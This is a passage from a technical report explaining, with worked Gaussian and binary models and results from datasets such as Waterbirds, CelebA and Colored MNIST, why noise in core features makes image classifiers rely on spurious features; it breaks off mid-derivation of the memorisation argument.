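# How the reliability of core features shapes a classifier's reliance on spurious features

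## Core features, spurious features and the meanings of reliability

An image classifier learns from pictures that people have labelled to assign each new picture to one of a fixed set of classes. It learns to use whatever in those pictures helps predict the label. A core feature is one whose relation to the label stays the same when the classifier goes into use. For example, a duck's bill and webbed feet mark it as a duck whether it is on a pond or a lawn. A spurious feature predicts the label in training but may stop doing so in use. If nearly all the ducks in the training pictures are swimming, the pond is a spurious feature, and a classifier that relies on it has taken a shortcut.

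Core features can still be poor guides to an image's class. In a photo of a duck on a pond, the duck may be tiny or half hidden by a reed while the pond fills the frame, which makes the pond the better clue in the training images. The more often this happens, the more a classifier gains by using the pond. Researchers have tried to work out how strongly this encourages reliance on spurious features, and why. Most of what they know comes from small mathematical models and from image datasets they built or sorted for the purpose, two of which are used repeatedly.

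### Waterbirds and CelebA

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) made the Waterbirds dataset by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto water backgrounds (oceans and lakes) or land backgrounds (bamboo and broadleaf forests). The dataset labels seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, puffins and mallards, as waterbirds and all other species as landbirds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear against water and 95% of landbirds appear against land.

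The images fall into four groups by label and background. *Language-assisted Vision Model Debugger* (2023) gives their shares of the training set: 73% landbirds on land, 22% waterbirds on water, 4% landbirds on water and 1% waterbirds on land. The two groups whose background matches the label are the majority groups, and the other two are the minority groups. The smallest group, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 images.

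*Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild* (2014) introduced CelebA, a database of celebrity faces with more than eight million attribute labels. Sagawa and colleagues used CelebA with hair colour (blond or dark) as the label and gender as the spurious attribute. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men.

The split into majority and minority groups fits Waterbirds well but CelebA only loosely. In CelebA, dark-haired women make up 44% of the images, dark-haired men 41%, blond women 14% and blond men 1%. If one pairs "female" with "blond" and "male" with "dark", gender agrees with hair colour in only about 55% of the images. Someone who knew only the gender could do no better than to answer "dark" every time, which is right for 85% of the images. Gender does shift the odds, since about a quarter of the women are blond, compared with about one man in fifty. The group that needs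 attention in CelebA is the rare one, blond men.

### Average accuracy and worst-group accuracy

The ordinary way to train a classifier is empirical risk minimisation (ERM). It looks for the parameters $\theta$ that minimise the average loss over the $n$ training examples,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i),$$

where the loss $\ell$ is a number that grows as the prediction for input $x_i$ gets further from the label $y_i$. Because this is a plain average, a group with 1% of the examples has 1% of the weight.

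Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet50, a standard image network, in this way until it fitted practically every training image, minority groups included. On new images it was right 97.3% of the time on Waterbirds and 94.8% on CelebA. These are averages. On whichever group it did worst, its accuracy was 60.0% on Waterbirds and 41.1% on CelebA, and this second kind of figure is the worst-group accuracy. (The Waterbirds test set shows each kind of bird equally often on land and on water, to get enough minority images to measure. The 97.3% weights the groups by their training shares.)

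For comparison, a classifier that used only the background would score about 95% on average in Waterbirds and zero on both minority groups, so the network evidently uses the bird to some extent. It is harder to tell how much, because worst-group accuracy is only an indirect sign of reliance. Strictly, reliance is how far a model's output changes when one feature changes and everything else stays fixed. A group can also be hard to classify for unrelated reasons, such as noisier labels, a complication of real datasets that *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) points out.

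The 1% group matters because the mix of groups can change after training. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes the training and deployment distributions as mixtures of the same groups with different weights. If the distribution within each group stays the same, overall accuracy is a weighted average of the group accuracies, so it can't fall below worst-group accuracy, whatever the new weights are.

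Out-of-distribution (OOD) testing uses data from a different distribution than the training data, and it can be harsher than a reweighting. In *Spawrious*, Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) generated photographs of four dog breeds in different places. In one version, nearly all the training labradors stand on dirt and nearly all the training bulldogs stand in a desert, but every test labrador stands in a desert, a combination that appears in no training image.

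Lynch and colleagues also think that Waterbirds and CelebA have become too easy. They cite earlier work in which simply balancing the classes removed most of the difficulty. The datasets remain in use, and *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) includes Waterbirds. Their simplicity is an advantage for studying feature noise, since everyone agrees on which feature is core and which is spurious.

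### Which features count as spurious

That agreement is less common elsewhere. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 287 papers and found only 12 (about 4%) that used "spurious" in the causal sense standard in statistics. Of the papers reviewed, 44% judged a correlation by whether it generalises to unseen data, and 36% by whether it seemed relevant to the task.

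Three definitions are relevant to the evidence about noise. The first is causal. Lynch and colleagues start from a feature that often occurs with a class but neither causes it nor results from it. The second is based on test accuracy. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) describes a line of work in which a shortcut is any feature that gives high accuracy on data like the training data but fails when the distribution shifts. The third is based on stability. *Freeze then Train* (Ye, Zou and Zhang, 2023) defines a feature as core if the distribution of the label given that feature is the same in training and in testing, and as spurious otherwise. From here on, "core" and "spurious" are used in this third sense.

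The definitions can give different answers about the same feature. Bell and Wang give the example of the tides and the brightness of the night, which are correlated because both depend on the phase of the moon. Neither causes the other, so a statistician would call the correlation spurious. But it will still hold next year and can be used for prediction, so under the stability definition it is a core feature. Whether a feature counts as stable depends on which environments one considers, and one that has been stable so far may turn out not to be. For that reason, *Learning Causal Models Online* (2020) does not call stable features causal. The range of environments is at least clear in Waterbirds, where it consists of new mixtures of the same four groups.

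### The notation

Much of the theory works with a stripped-down Waterbirds in which each feature is a single number. The setup here follows Sagawa and colleagues (2020). The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, each half the time. The core feature is centred on the label and has standard deviation $\sigma$, and the spurious attribute $a$, also $+1$ or $-1$, equals $y$ with probability $p$:

$$x_{\text{core}} \mid y \sim \mathcal{N}(y, \sigma^2), \qquad \Pr(a = y) = p.$$

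Examples with $a = y$ form the majority groups, and examples with $a = -y$ form the minority groups. When the correlation changes in deployment, $p$ changes, while $\sigma$ and the class balance stay the same. In the original version, the model also receives only a noisy reading of $a$, with its own standard deviation, so the spurious feature can be unreliable both because $a$ disagrees with the label and because the reading is imprecise.

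The predictivity of a feature is the accuracy of the best prediction from that feature alone. For $a$ this is $p$, as long as $p$ is at least one half. For the core feature, the best rule is to guess the sign of $x_{\text{core}}$. This rule fails only when noise pushes the value past zero, a distance of 1 from the class mean, so its accuracy is $\Phi(1/\sigma)$, where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $t$. The accuracy is 97.7% when $\sigma = 0.5$, 84.1% when $\sigma = 1$ and 69.1% when $\sigma = 2$. If $p$ is 0.95, as in Waterbirds, the spurious attribute becomes the better single predictor once $\sigma$ exceeds about 0.61. This threshold applies only to the model, because $\sigma$ is not defined for the bird photographs.

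### What can make a core feature unreliable

The $\sigma$ in this model stands for the spread of the feature around its class mean. Waterbirds vary, and some look a lot like landbirds. It is tempting to read the variance $\sigma^2$ as a direct measure of unreliability, but the variance depends on the units. Multiply the core feature by 10. The class means move to $+10$ and $-10$, the standard deviation becomes $10\sigma$, and the variance goes up a hundredfold. The best rule is still to guess the sign, and its accuracy is $\Phi(10/(10\sigma)) = \Phi(1/\sigma)$, exactly as before. In general, with class means at $\pm m$ and standard deviation $s$, predictivity is $\Phi(m/s)$, so the variance matters only relative to the distance between the means. Fixing the means at $\pm 1$ is what allows $\sigma$ to serve as a measure of reliability at all. (Rescaling can still affect availability, which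 is how easily a model picks a feature up.)

A core feature's reliability also depends on how many coordinates it has. In their simulations, Sagawa and colleagues used 100 core coordinates, each with independent noise of variance 100, which is large next to class means of $\pm 1$. Averaging the coordinates brings the variance down to $100/100 = 1$, so together they are about as informative as one core feature with $\sigma = 1$, and their predictivity is the same 84.1%.

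Measurement error can also make a core feature less predictive, as when the bird is typical of its class but the photograph is blurred. If the error is independent of everything else and normal with standard deviation $\tau$, the variances add and predictivity falls to $\Phi(1/\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \tau^2})$. In this model, the measured values alone are not enough to separate the error from natural spread. A better camera reduces $\tau$ but not $\sigma$, however. If the cameras in deployment differ from those in training, the relation between the measured feature and the label shifts, so the measured feature is no longer strictly core.

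Li and colleagues added random noise to the images in Colored MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits in which colour is the shortcut, and the network's bias towards colour grew. This fits the idea that noise in the core feature encourages reliance on shortcuts, but the noise was added to the whole image, including its colour, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of core noise.

A label can be wrong even when the core feature is clear. Colored MNIST includes such errors by design. *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data* (2023) describes how each label is flipped with probability 0.25, so a classifier that identifies every digit correctly still scores only 75%. Ye and colleagues use "core noise" only for this randomness in the label, while this report also uses it for noise in the core feature itself. They put the core noise of Waterbirds at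 0% and its spurious noise at 5%, the share of birds on the "wrong" background.

The true figure is slightly above zero. In *MaskTune*, Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues (2022) found landbirds mislabelled as waterbirds and backgrounds that already contained other birds. After they corrected the labels and removed the ambiguous images, ERM reached a worst-group accuracy of 80.8%, compared with 60% in the original paper. Cleaner data may not account for the whole gain, because the two figures come from separate training runs and training settings matter a great deal on this dataset. In the original experiments, ERM's worst-group accuracy dropped from 60.0% to 6.7% when Sagawa and colleagues stopped training early.

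In CelebA, the labels for the core attribute, blond hair, are clearly less consistent than those for the spurious one, gender. In *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (Wu, Bezold and colleagues, 2022), two people independently labelled the same 1,000 images and disagreed about blond hair in 101 and about gender in 23. The paper also reports 5,068 pairs of duplicate faces in the dataset, with existing labels that contradicted each other on blond hair in 112 pairs and on gender in 12. These counts measure how consistently people apply the labels, which may not match how easily a network can read hair colour or gender from the pixels.

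Finally, "unreliable" can just mean that the core feature has low predictivity. Spread, measurement error and wrong labels all lower predictivity. Even a feature with no randomness can have low predictivity if it is too coarse for the task, such as an outline that a gull shares with some landbirds. Predictivity is a convenient summary, but features with the same predictivity can differ in ways that affect learning. A core feature with $\sigma \approx 1.48$ has a predictivity of 75%, and so does a noiseless core feature with a quarter of its labels flipped. In the first case, some labels are much easier to predict than others. A core value of 3 means a 94% chance that the label is $+1$, while a value of 0.1 means a chance only slightly above 50%. With flipped labels, every label has the same 25% chance of being wrong, whatever the value of the core feature.

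## Why the best predictor uses a spurious feature when the core feature is noisy

When reeds half hide a duck, the water around it is good evidence of what it is, and a classifier that ignored the water would get more such photographs wrong. This is the simplest account of how noise in a core feature leads to reliance on a spurious one, and it has three premises:

1. The core feature leaves some uncertainty about the label.
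2. The spurious feature carries information about what the core feature leaves uncertain.
3. Training favours any information that lowers the average loss on the training data.

If all three hold, the Bayes-optimal classifier (the rule with the lowest possible error on the training distribution) will generally use both features. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) write that shortcut learning is commonly explained this way, with models learning the shortcut because the Bayes-optimal classifier depends on it and standard training is meant to find that classifier.

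The third premise can be stated exactly. Most classifiers train on the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct label. The average loss is lowest when the model outputs the true probability of each label given everything in the input. If a model already makes the best possible use of the core feature, adding the spurious attribute $a$ can lower its average loss by $I(y; a \mid x_{\text{core}})$. This is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much $a$ reveals about $y$ once $x_{\text{core}}$ is known. It is zero if $y$ and $a$ are independent given the core feature, and positive otherwise. So with unlimited data, using even a very weak spurious feature lowers the loss, as long as the second premise holds.

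### The rule for a Gaussian core feature

In the simplified Waterbirds model, the core feature is normal with mean $y$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and the spurious attribute $a$ equals $y$ with probability $p$. We also assume that the two are independent given the label, so among waterbirds, for example, the background is unrelated to how the bird looks.

The two classes are equally common, so by Bayes' rule the log-odds of the label are the sum of one term for each feature:

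$$\ln\frac{\Pr(y=+1 \mid x_{\text{core}}, a)}{\Pr(y=-1 \mid x_{\text{core}}, a)} = \frac{(x_{\text{core}}+1)^2 - (x_{\text{core}}-1)^2}{2\sigma^2} + a\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The first term simplifies to $2x_{\text{core}}/\sigma^2$. Writing $L$ for $\ln(p/(1-p))$, the Bayes-optimal classifier predicts the sign of

$$\frac{2x_{\text{core}}}{\sigma^2} + aL.$$

Log-odds add up like this for any two features that are independent given the label, and *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) combines stable and unstable features in the same way. (If the classes are not equally common, one also has to subtract the log-odds of the label before seeing either feature, which would otherwise count twice.)

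The weight on $a$ does not depend on $\sigma$, so noise in the core feature weakens the core evidence but not the spurious evidence. The rule is equivalent to a threshold on the core value that depends on $a$. When $a = +1$, it predicts $+1$ for any core value above $-\sigma^2L/2$. When $a = -1$, it requires a core value above $+\sigma^2L/2$. With $p = 0.9$, the threshold for $a = -1$ is 0.27 for $\sigma = 0.5$, 1.10 for $\sigma = 1$ and 4.39 for $\sigma = 2$. At $\sigma = 2$, a waterbird on land has to look far more like a waterbird than the average waterbird does to be classified as one.

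The error in each group follows directly. Take a minority example with $y = +1$ and so $a = -1$. The rule gets it wrong when the core value falls below $\sigma^2L/2$. The core value has mean 1 and standard deviation $\sigma$, so this happens with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sigma L}{2} - \frac{1}{\sigma}\right).$$

For a majority example, the threshold lies on the other side of zero, and the error is $\Phi(-\sigma L/2 - 1/\sigma)$. The following figures are calculated from these two formulas with $p = 0.9$, not taken from a published experiment.

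| $\sigma$ | Error of a core-only rule, either group | Bayes-optimal: majority error | Bayes-optimal: minority error | Bayes-optimal: average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 0.5% | 7% | 1% |
| 1 | 16% | 2% | 54% | 7% |
| 2 | 31% | 0.4% | 96% | 10% |

At $\sigma = 1$, using the spurious attribute cuts the average error by more than half but more than triples the minority error. At $\sigma = 2$, the core feature hardly matters, since a rule that used only $a$ would also have an average error of 10%. The minority error passes 50% at $\sigma \approx 0.95$, where a rule that used only the core feature would still be right 85% of the time.

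We can measure reliance directly by flipping $a$ and leaving the core feature alone. This changes the predicted class for every input between the two thresholds, which is 7% of inputs at $\sigma = 0.5$, 52% at $\sigma = 1$ and 95% at $\sigma = 2$. Measurement error has the same effect as natural spread, because the two variances add. If $\sigma$ is 0.5 and a worse camera photographs the same birds, adding an error with variance 0.75, the total variance rises from 0.25 to 1. The best rule for the new photographs then has a minority error of 54% instead of 7%.

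The calculation also works if the spurious feature is Gaussian. In an appendix, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, consider a spurious feature that is centred on the label with its own noise. The best rule adds the two features, each divided by its variance, much as one would combine two thermometers of different quality. (The paper prints standard deviations where the variances belong.)

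As the core noise goes to zero, the core feature's weight grows without limit and the spurious feature stops affecting the prediction. The effect is already negligible at $\sigma = 0.15$, the value that *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) uses in a similar model, because the threshold moves by only about 0.02. Yet Nagarajan and colleagues and Puli and colleagues point out that trained networks rely on spurious features even when the core feature determines the label, and they count Waterbirds and CelebA as examples. Noise in the core feature therefore can't fully explain why networks rely on spurious features.

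### Two binary features and Colored MNIST

A Gaussian core feature gives stronger evidence for some examples than for others. Even when it is noisy on average, some birds are clear enough that it outweighs the background. With a binary core feature, the strength of the evidence is the same for every example. If the core feature is right with probability $q$ and the spurious attribute is right with probability $p$, they shift the log-odds by $\ln(q/(1-q))$ and $\ln(p/(1-p))$ respectively, each toward the class it indicates. When they disagree, the best prediction follows the feature with the larger shift, which is always the more reliable one.

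The predicted class therefore changes abruptly as $q$ crosses $p$. If $q$ is slightly higher than $p$, the rule follows the core feature and its error is $1-q$ in both groups. If $q$ is slightly lower, the rule follows the spurious feature and gets every majority example right and every minority example wrong. The Gaussian model has no such jump when the two features are equally predictive. With both at 90%, the best rule's minority error is about 34%.

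The predicted probabilities still change gradually in the binary case. Suppose $q$ is 97.7% and $p$ is 90%. The best rule always predicts the class that the core feature indicates, but its confidence is 99.7% when the spurious feature agrees and 83% when it doesn't. Using the spurious feature this way doesn't change accuracy, but it lowers the log loss, which depends on the probabilities.

Colored MNIST is close to this binary model. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, built it from grey images of handwritten digits. They gave each image a preliminary label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9, then flipped that label with probability 0.25 to get the final one. They then coloured each image red or green so that colour matched the final label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other, and only 10% in the test environment.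 They wanted data on which ordinary training would fail, to test invariant risk minimisation, a method that looks for features whose relation to the label is the same in every training environment.

Digit shape predicts the label correctly 75% of the time, and colour does so 85% of the time on average across the two training environments. The best rule for the pooled training data always predicts the label that colour indicates. Shape affects only the rule's confidence, which is 94% when shape and colour agree and 65% when they conflict. The rule is right 85% of the time in training but 10% in the test environment.

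Arjovsky and colleagues trained small neural networks on the pooled data with ERM and averaged ten runs. Accuracy was 87.4% on the training environments and 17.1% on the test environment. A network that saw only grey images scored 73.5% and 73.0%, close to the ceiling of 75% for any rule based on shape alone. So ERM behaved much as the Bayes-optimal rule would. No rule based on shape and colour can be expected to exceed 85% on the training mixture, so the extra two points presumably come from memorised labels. The test accuracy is a little above the 10% expected from always following the colour, which suggests that the network sometimes went against it.

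A Gaussian core feature with the same 75% predictivity ($\sigma \approx 1.48$), combined with an 85% reliable colour, would give a minority error of about 73% instead of 100%, and an average error of 13% instead of 15%. The errors are lower because some core values are extreme enough to outweigh the colour, and those predictions are usually right. So predictivity alone does not determine how much the best classifier relies on the spurious feature.

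Unlike the binary model, a real network also has to extract both features from pixels. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) treats Colored MNIST as an abstract problem with two bits and includes a version in which colour is the stable feature and the digit is the spurious one. Both versions are the same abstract problem, but the trained networks behaved differently.

### Errors in variables

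The argument carries over to regression, where the model predicts a number instead of a class. In an example from Arjovsky and colleagues, a cause $X_1$ produces the target $Y$ with added noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and $Y$ in turn produces an effect $X_2$ with added noise of variance 1. The best prediction of $Y$ from both is

$$\hat{Y} = \frac{1}{\sigma^2+1}X_1 + \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+1}X_2.$$

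The best predictor puts all its weight on the cause when $\sigma^2 = 0$, but 91% of it on the effect when $\sigma^2 = 10$. The effect's relation to $Y$ may not hold in a different environment.

Here the noise enters between the cause and the target. Statisticians have long studied a related case, known as errors in variables, in which the cause determines the target but the model sees only a noisy measurement of the cause. With a single predictor, the result is that the estimated slope is too small. Lecture notes by Sørensen (2025), *Bias of the OLS estimator when the regressor is measured with error*, derive the formula. If the true slope is $\beta$ and the measurement is $x + e$, then the least-squares slope approaches

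$$\beta\,\frac{\operatorname{var}(x)}{\operatorname{var}(x)+\operatorname{var}(e)}$$

as the amount of data grows. If the error varies as much as the true value does, the slope halves. An extreme measurement is usually extreme partly because of error, so the best prediction from it is closer to the average. More data won't help, because the slope that least squares settles on is the best one for predicting from the noisy measurement.

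If the model also has a second variable that is correlated with the true cause, that variable picks up weight even if it has no effect of its own. Khani and Liang (2019), in *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups*, work this out for membership of a group. They use the example of an entrance exam score that depends on a student's knowledge $z$, which a model can observe only through noisy evidence such as earlier exams. Their numerical example can be read in these terms. The target $y$ is equal to $z$. Students in group 0 have an average knowledge of 1 and students in group 1 an average of 4, and group 0 is twice as large. Within the groups the variance of $z$ is 0.5 and 1, which gives a weighted average of 2/3. (The paper at one point makes group 1 the larger one, but its results fit only this arrangement.)

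If the model could see $z$ itself, it would put a weight of 1 on it and 0 on the group. Now let it see $x = z + u$ instead, where $u$ is independent noise with variance $\tau^2$. According to the paper's formulas, the weights become

$$\text{weight on } x = \frac{2/3}{2/3+\tau^2}, \qquad \text{weight on group} = 3\cdot\frac{\tau^2}{2/3+\tau^2},$$

where 3 is the difference between the group averages. With $\tau^2 = 1$ the prediction is $0.6 + 0.4x + 1.8g$, where $g$ is 0 or 1. Take two students who both have a true knowledge of 2.5. On average over the noise, the model predicts 1.6 for the one in group 0 and 3.4 for the one in group 1. The weight on the group is about 0.8 when $\tau^2$ is 0.25 and about 2.6 when it is 4. As the noise grows further, it approaches 3 and the model simply predicts the group average.

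Khani and Liang also ran the experiment on real data: crime rates in 1,994 US communities, the final grades of 20,798 law students and the final grades of 649 secondary school students. They added normal noise of equal variance to every feature except group membership (race or sex) and refitted a linear regression. In the datasets where the groups had different averages, the weight on group membership rose as the noise increased. This is some of the more direct evidence that noise in core features increases reliance on spurious features outside artificial data, though only for linear models with 25 to 91 features, most of which are not known to be causes of the outcome.

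Social scientists face the same problem when they control for a variable that is measured with noise. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, simulated 120 summer days on which hot weather increased both ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools. Sales and deaths had a correlation of 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced this to $-0.02$, as it should. Controlling instead for people's ratings of how hot it felt, in which only 40% of the variance reflected the actual temperature, left a correlation of 0.33. Over 10,000 repetitions of the simulation, a spurious association remained in 92% of the runs.

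In their analysis, false findings were most common when the measurements were moderately reliable, which seems to conflict with the idea that more noise in the core feature means more reliance on the spurious one. *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* (Zoh, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) traced the pattern to an assumption that both variables are measured equally badly. When only the measurement of the true cause gets worse, the spurious association rises steadily. Suppose temperature correlates at 0.7 with both sales and deaths. By their formula, the association left after controlling for measured temperature is 0 if the measurement is perfect, 0.16 if 80% of its variance reflects the true temperature, 0.37 if 40% does and 0.49 if none does.

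If the sales figures become equally noisy, the association rises at first and then fades, because a proxy that is noisy enough is useless too. Adding noise to a whole image, as Li and colleagues did with Colored MNIST, could therefore increase or decrease reliance on colour, depending on which feature the noise degrades more.

### Label noise that the spurious feature does not share

The second premise can fail even when the core feature is noisy and the spurious feature predicts the label fairly well. Two versions of Colored MNIST illustrate this. In both, shape identifies the digit perfectly, but a quarter of the labels are flipped at random, so shape predicts the label with 75% accuracy.

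In the first version, colour depends on the digit's true class and matches it 90% of the time. It therefore matches the final label $0.9 \times 0.75 + 0.1 \times 0.25 = 70\%$ of the time. Although colour is correlated with the label, it adds no information once the shape is known, because the shape already reveals the true class and neither feature indicates which labels have been flipped. The best prediction therefore has a confidence of 75% whatever the colour is.

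In the second version, colour follows the final label, flips included, and matches it 70% of the time. Both features are just as predictive as before, but a colour that disagrees with the shape now makes it more likely that the label was flipped. The best prediction has a confidence of 87.5% when shape and colour agree and only 56% when they don't. If colour matched the final label more than 75% of the time, as it does in the original dataset, the best prediction would follow colour whenever the two disagreed. In the first version, it would still follow shape, however strongly colour correlated with the true class.

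So two tasks with the same core noise, and even the same predictivity for both features, can differ completely in how much the best classifier relies on the spurious feature. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021) make this distinction in general terms in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. They call the core features fully informative if the rest of the input adds no information about the label once the core features are known, and partially informative otherwise. A fully informative core feature can still be a poor predictor. Their model of the fully informative case includes random label flips, which must be independent of both the core and the spurious features.

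*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2020) tested several ways of producing the colour, including one in which colour depends on whether the label was flipped. In training, green mostly marks the images with a flipped label. If the two digit classes are equally common, colour alone is useless for predicting the label, but a classifier that also uses shape can read the digit and reverse its answer whenever the colour signals a flip. By calculation, this raises the best accuracy on the pooled training data from 75% to 85%. ERM evidently learned something similar, because its error was about 70%, worse than guessing, in the test environment, where the colour signal was reversed. A classifier can thus rely on a spurious feature that does not predict the label by itself, provided that the feature tracks the noise in the core feature.

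Ahuja and colleagues (2020) also made a version with no label flips, in which they selected images so that digit and colour usually matched. Shape then determines the label, so colour adds no information. Their theory implies that ERM learns to ignore colour in this version, given enough data. In the versions where colour carried information about the flips, ERM did badly however much data it had. The argument about the best predictor implies this result, since it assumes unlimited data. If ERM relies on colour in small samples where colour adds no information, that needs a different explanation.

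The distinction applies to Gaussian features as well as flipped labels. For Gaussian features, the best weights are $2\Sigma^{-1}\mu$, where $\mu$ holds the class means and $\Sigma$ the variances and covariances of the noise. *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2021) states this result and notes that the optimal classifier uses features that are informative but not stable. The covariances can determine whether a spurious feature gets any weight. Suppose the core feature is the label plus noise of variance 1, and the spurious feature is the core feature plus further independent noise of variance 1. The spurious feature's weight is then zero. If the spurious feature is instead the label plus its own independent noise of variance 2, it is just as predictive on its own as before, but its weight is half that of the core feature.

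Ahuja and colleagues (2021) think that most datasets with human labels are of the fully informative kind, because people label a digit by its shape and ignore its colour. They mention an exception for blurred objects, where a person may also go by the background, so that the label depends on it directly. The mislabelled birds in Waterbirds are probably another exception. Sagawa and colleagues matched the backgrounds to the labels, so a landbird mislabelled as a waterbird will usually be on water, and the background helps to predict the mistake. CelebA is also an exception if people's inconsistent judgements about blond hair differ between pictures of men and pictures of women, which a simple count of disagreements doesn't show.

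### Whether this reliance is a mistake

A classifier that behaves like this is arguably doing nothing wrong, since by definition no rule has a lower average error on the training distribution than the Bayes-optimal one. In the Gaussian model with $\sigma = 1$ and $p = 0.9$, ignoring the spurious attribute would raise the average error from 7% to 16%. A birdwatcher who ignored the habitat of a half-hidden bird would lose accuracy in the same way.

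The objection is correct about average error on the training distribution. Criticism of the classifier has to rest on something else, such as how its errors are distributed. The rule with 7% average error gets 54% of minority examples wrong, compared with 16% for the core-only rule. Whether that is acceptable depends on the application, and removing the spurious feature also has drawbacks. In Khani and Liang's entrance exam example, a model without access to group membership underestimates students in the high-scoring group by 0.55 on average and overestimates those in the other group by 0.27. Adding group membership removes these biases, but students with the same knowledge then get predictions 1.8 apart.

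The other candidate is deployment. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) gives a short argument for a model $h$ that predicts a number. Let $\bar{h}$ be the same model with its output averaged over the spurious feature, so that it depends only on the core feature. If the spurious feature adds no information about the target in deployment, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(h-y)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(\bar{h}-y)^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(h-\bar{h})^2\big].$$

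The last term is the variation in the output that comes from the spurious feature. It is positive for any model that relies on that feature, so removing the reliance always lowers the error if the spurious correlation disappears in deployment. If the correlation persists, even in a weaker form, the feature still carries some information, and discarding it may raise the error.

One compromise is to keep the spurious feature but re-estimate its relation to the label in the new setting. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* does this using predictions from the stable feature. In the Gaussian model, this would mean keeping the term $2x_{\text{core}}/\sigma^2$ and replacing $L$ with a value that suits the new $p$. A classifier from ordinary training can't make that adjustment, because it was fit only to data with the old $p$.

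## How core noise raises the cost of memorising the training data

The argument about the best predictor assumes unlimited data. Real training sets are finite, and many networks are overparameterised, meaning they have enough parameters to fit every training example, noise included. Such a network can reach zero training error in many ways. It could classify by the bird and memorise the half-hidden ducks as exceptions, or classify by the background and memorise the ducks on lawns. Both solutions fit the training data perfectly, but in 2020 Sagawa and colleagues proposed that training favours the one with fewer exceptions to memorise.

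The noisier the core feature, the more training examples a classifier that relies on it has to memorise. Suppose there are 3,000 training examples, 300 of them in the minority groups. A classifier that uses only the spurious attribute has to memorise those 300, while one that uses only the core feature has to memorise every example whose core value noise has pushed to the wrong side of zero. In the Gaussian model, that is about 68 examples when $\sigma = 0.5$, 476 when $\sigma = 1$ and 926 when $\sigma = 2$, spread over all the groups. Using the core feature therefore requires less memorising than using the spurious attribute only when $\sigma$ is below about 0.78.

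### Memorising through noise dimensions

To make this precise, Sagawa and colleagues studied a linear classifier in the same Gaussian model, with the standard deviation of the core feature now written $\sigma_{\text{core}}$. The input also includes a noisy reading of the spurious attribute and $N$ further noise coordinates:

$$x_{\text{spu}} \mid a \sim \mathcal{N}(a, \sigma_{\text{spu}}^2), \qquad x_{\text{noise}} \sim \mathcal{N}\!\left(0, \tfrac{\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}{N} I_N\right).$$

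The noise coordinates represent whatever is peculiar to one image, such as the exact arrangement of the reeds, and carry no information about the label or the attribute. The spurious-core information ratio is $\sigma_{\text{core}}^2/\sigma_{\text{spu}}^2$. When it is high, the input shows the background more clearly than it shows the bird.

If $N$ is much larger than the number of examples $n$, the noise vectors of any two examples are almost perpendicular. Adding a multiple of one example's noise vector to the weights therefore changes the output on that example and almost no other, so memorising one duck on a lawn this way doesn't help the model classify another. The noise part of the weights has the form $\sum_i \alpha_i x_{\text{noise}}^{(i)}$, and the model counts as having memorised example $i$ if $|\alpha_i|$ is at least $\gamma^2/\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2$, for a fixed constant $\gamma$.

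### Why training leads to small weights

Once a linear classifier gets every training example right, lengthening its weights keeps lowering the logistic loss (the log loss for two classes) without ever bringing it to zero. What matters is the direction in which the weights grow. Earlier work had shown that gradient descent, the usual step-by-step method of lowering the loss, ends up in the direction of the max-margin classifier. This is the separating rule that keeps the nearest training point as far from the boundary as possible. A penalty on the squared length of the weights leads to the same rule as the penalty shrinks to zero. Up to scale, the max-margin classifier is also the minimum-norm separator, which solves

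$$\min_w \|w\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i\,(w \cdot x_i) \ge 1 \ \text{ for every } i.$$

Memorising adds to this norm. Shifting the output on one example by an amount $m$ takes $|\alpha_i| = m/\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2$, which adds $m^2/\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2$ to the squared norm. Let $f_i = w_{\text{core}}x_{\text{core}} + w_{\text{spu}}x_{\text{spu}}$ be the part of the output that comes from the two real features. Memorisation only has to make up what $f_i$ lacks, so the problem becomes

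$$\min_{w_{\text{core}},\, w_{\text{spu}}} \; w_{\text{core}}^2 + w_{\text{spu}}^2 + \frac{1}{\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}\sum_{i=1}^n \max(0,\, 1 - y_i f_i)^2.$$

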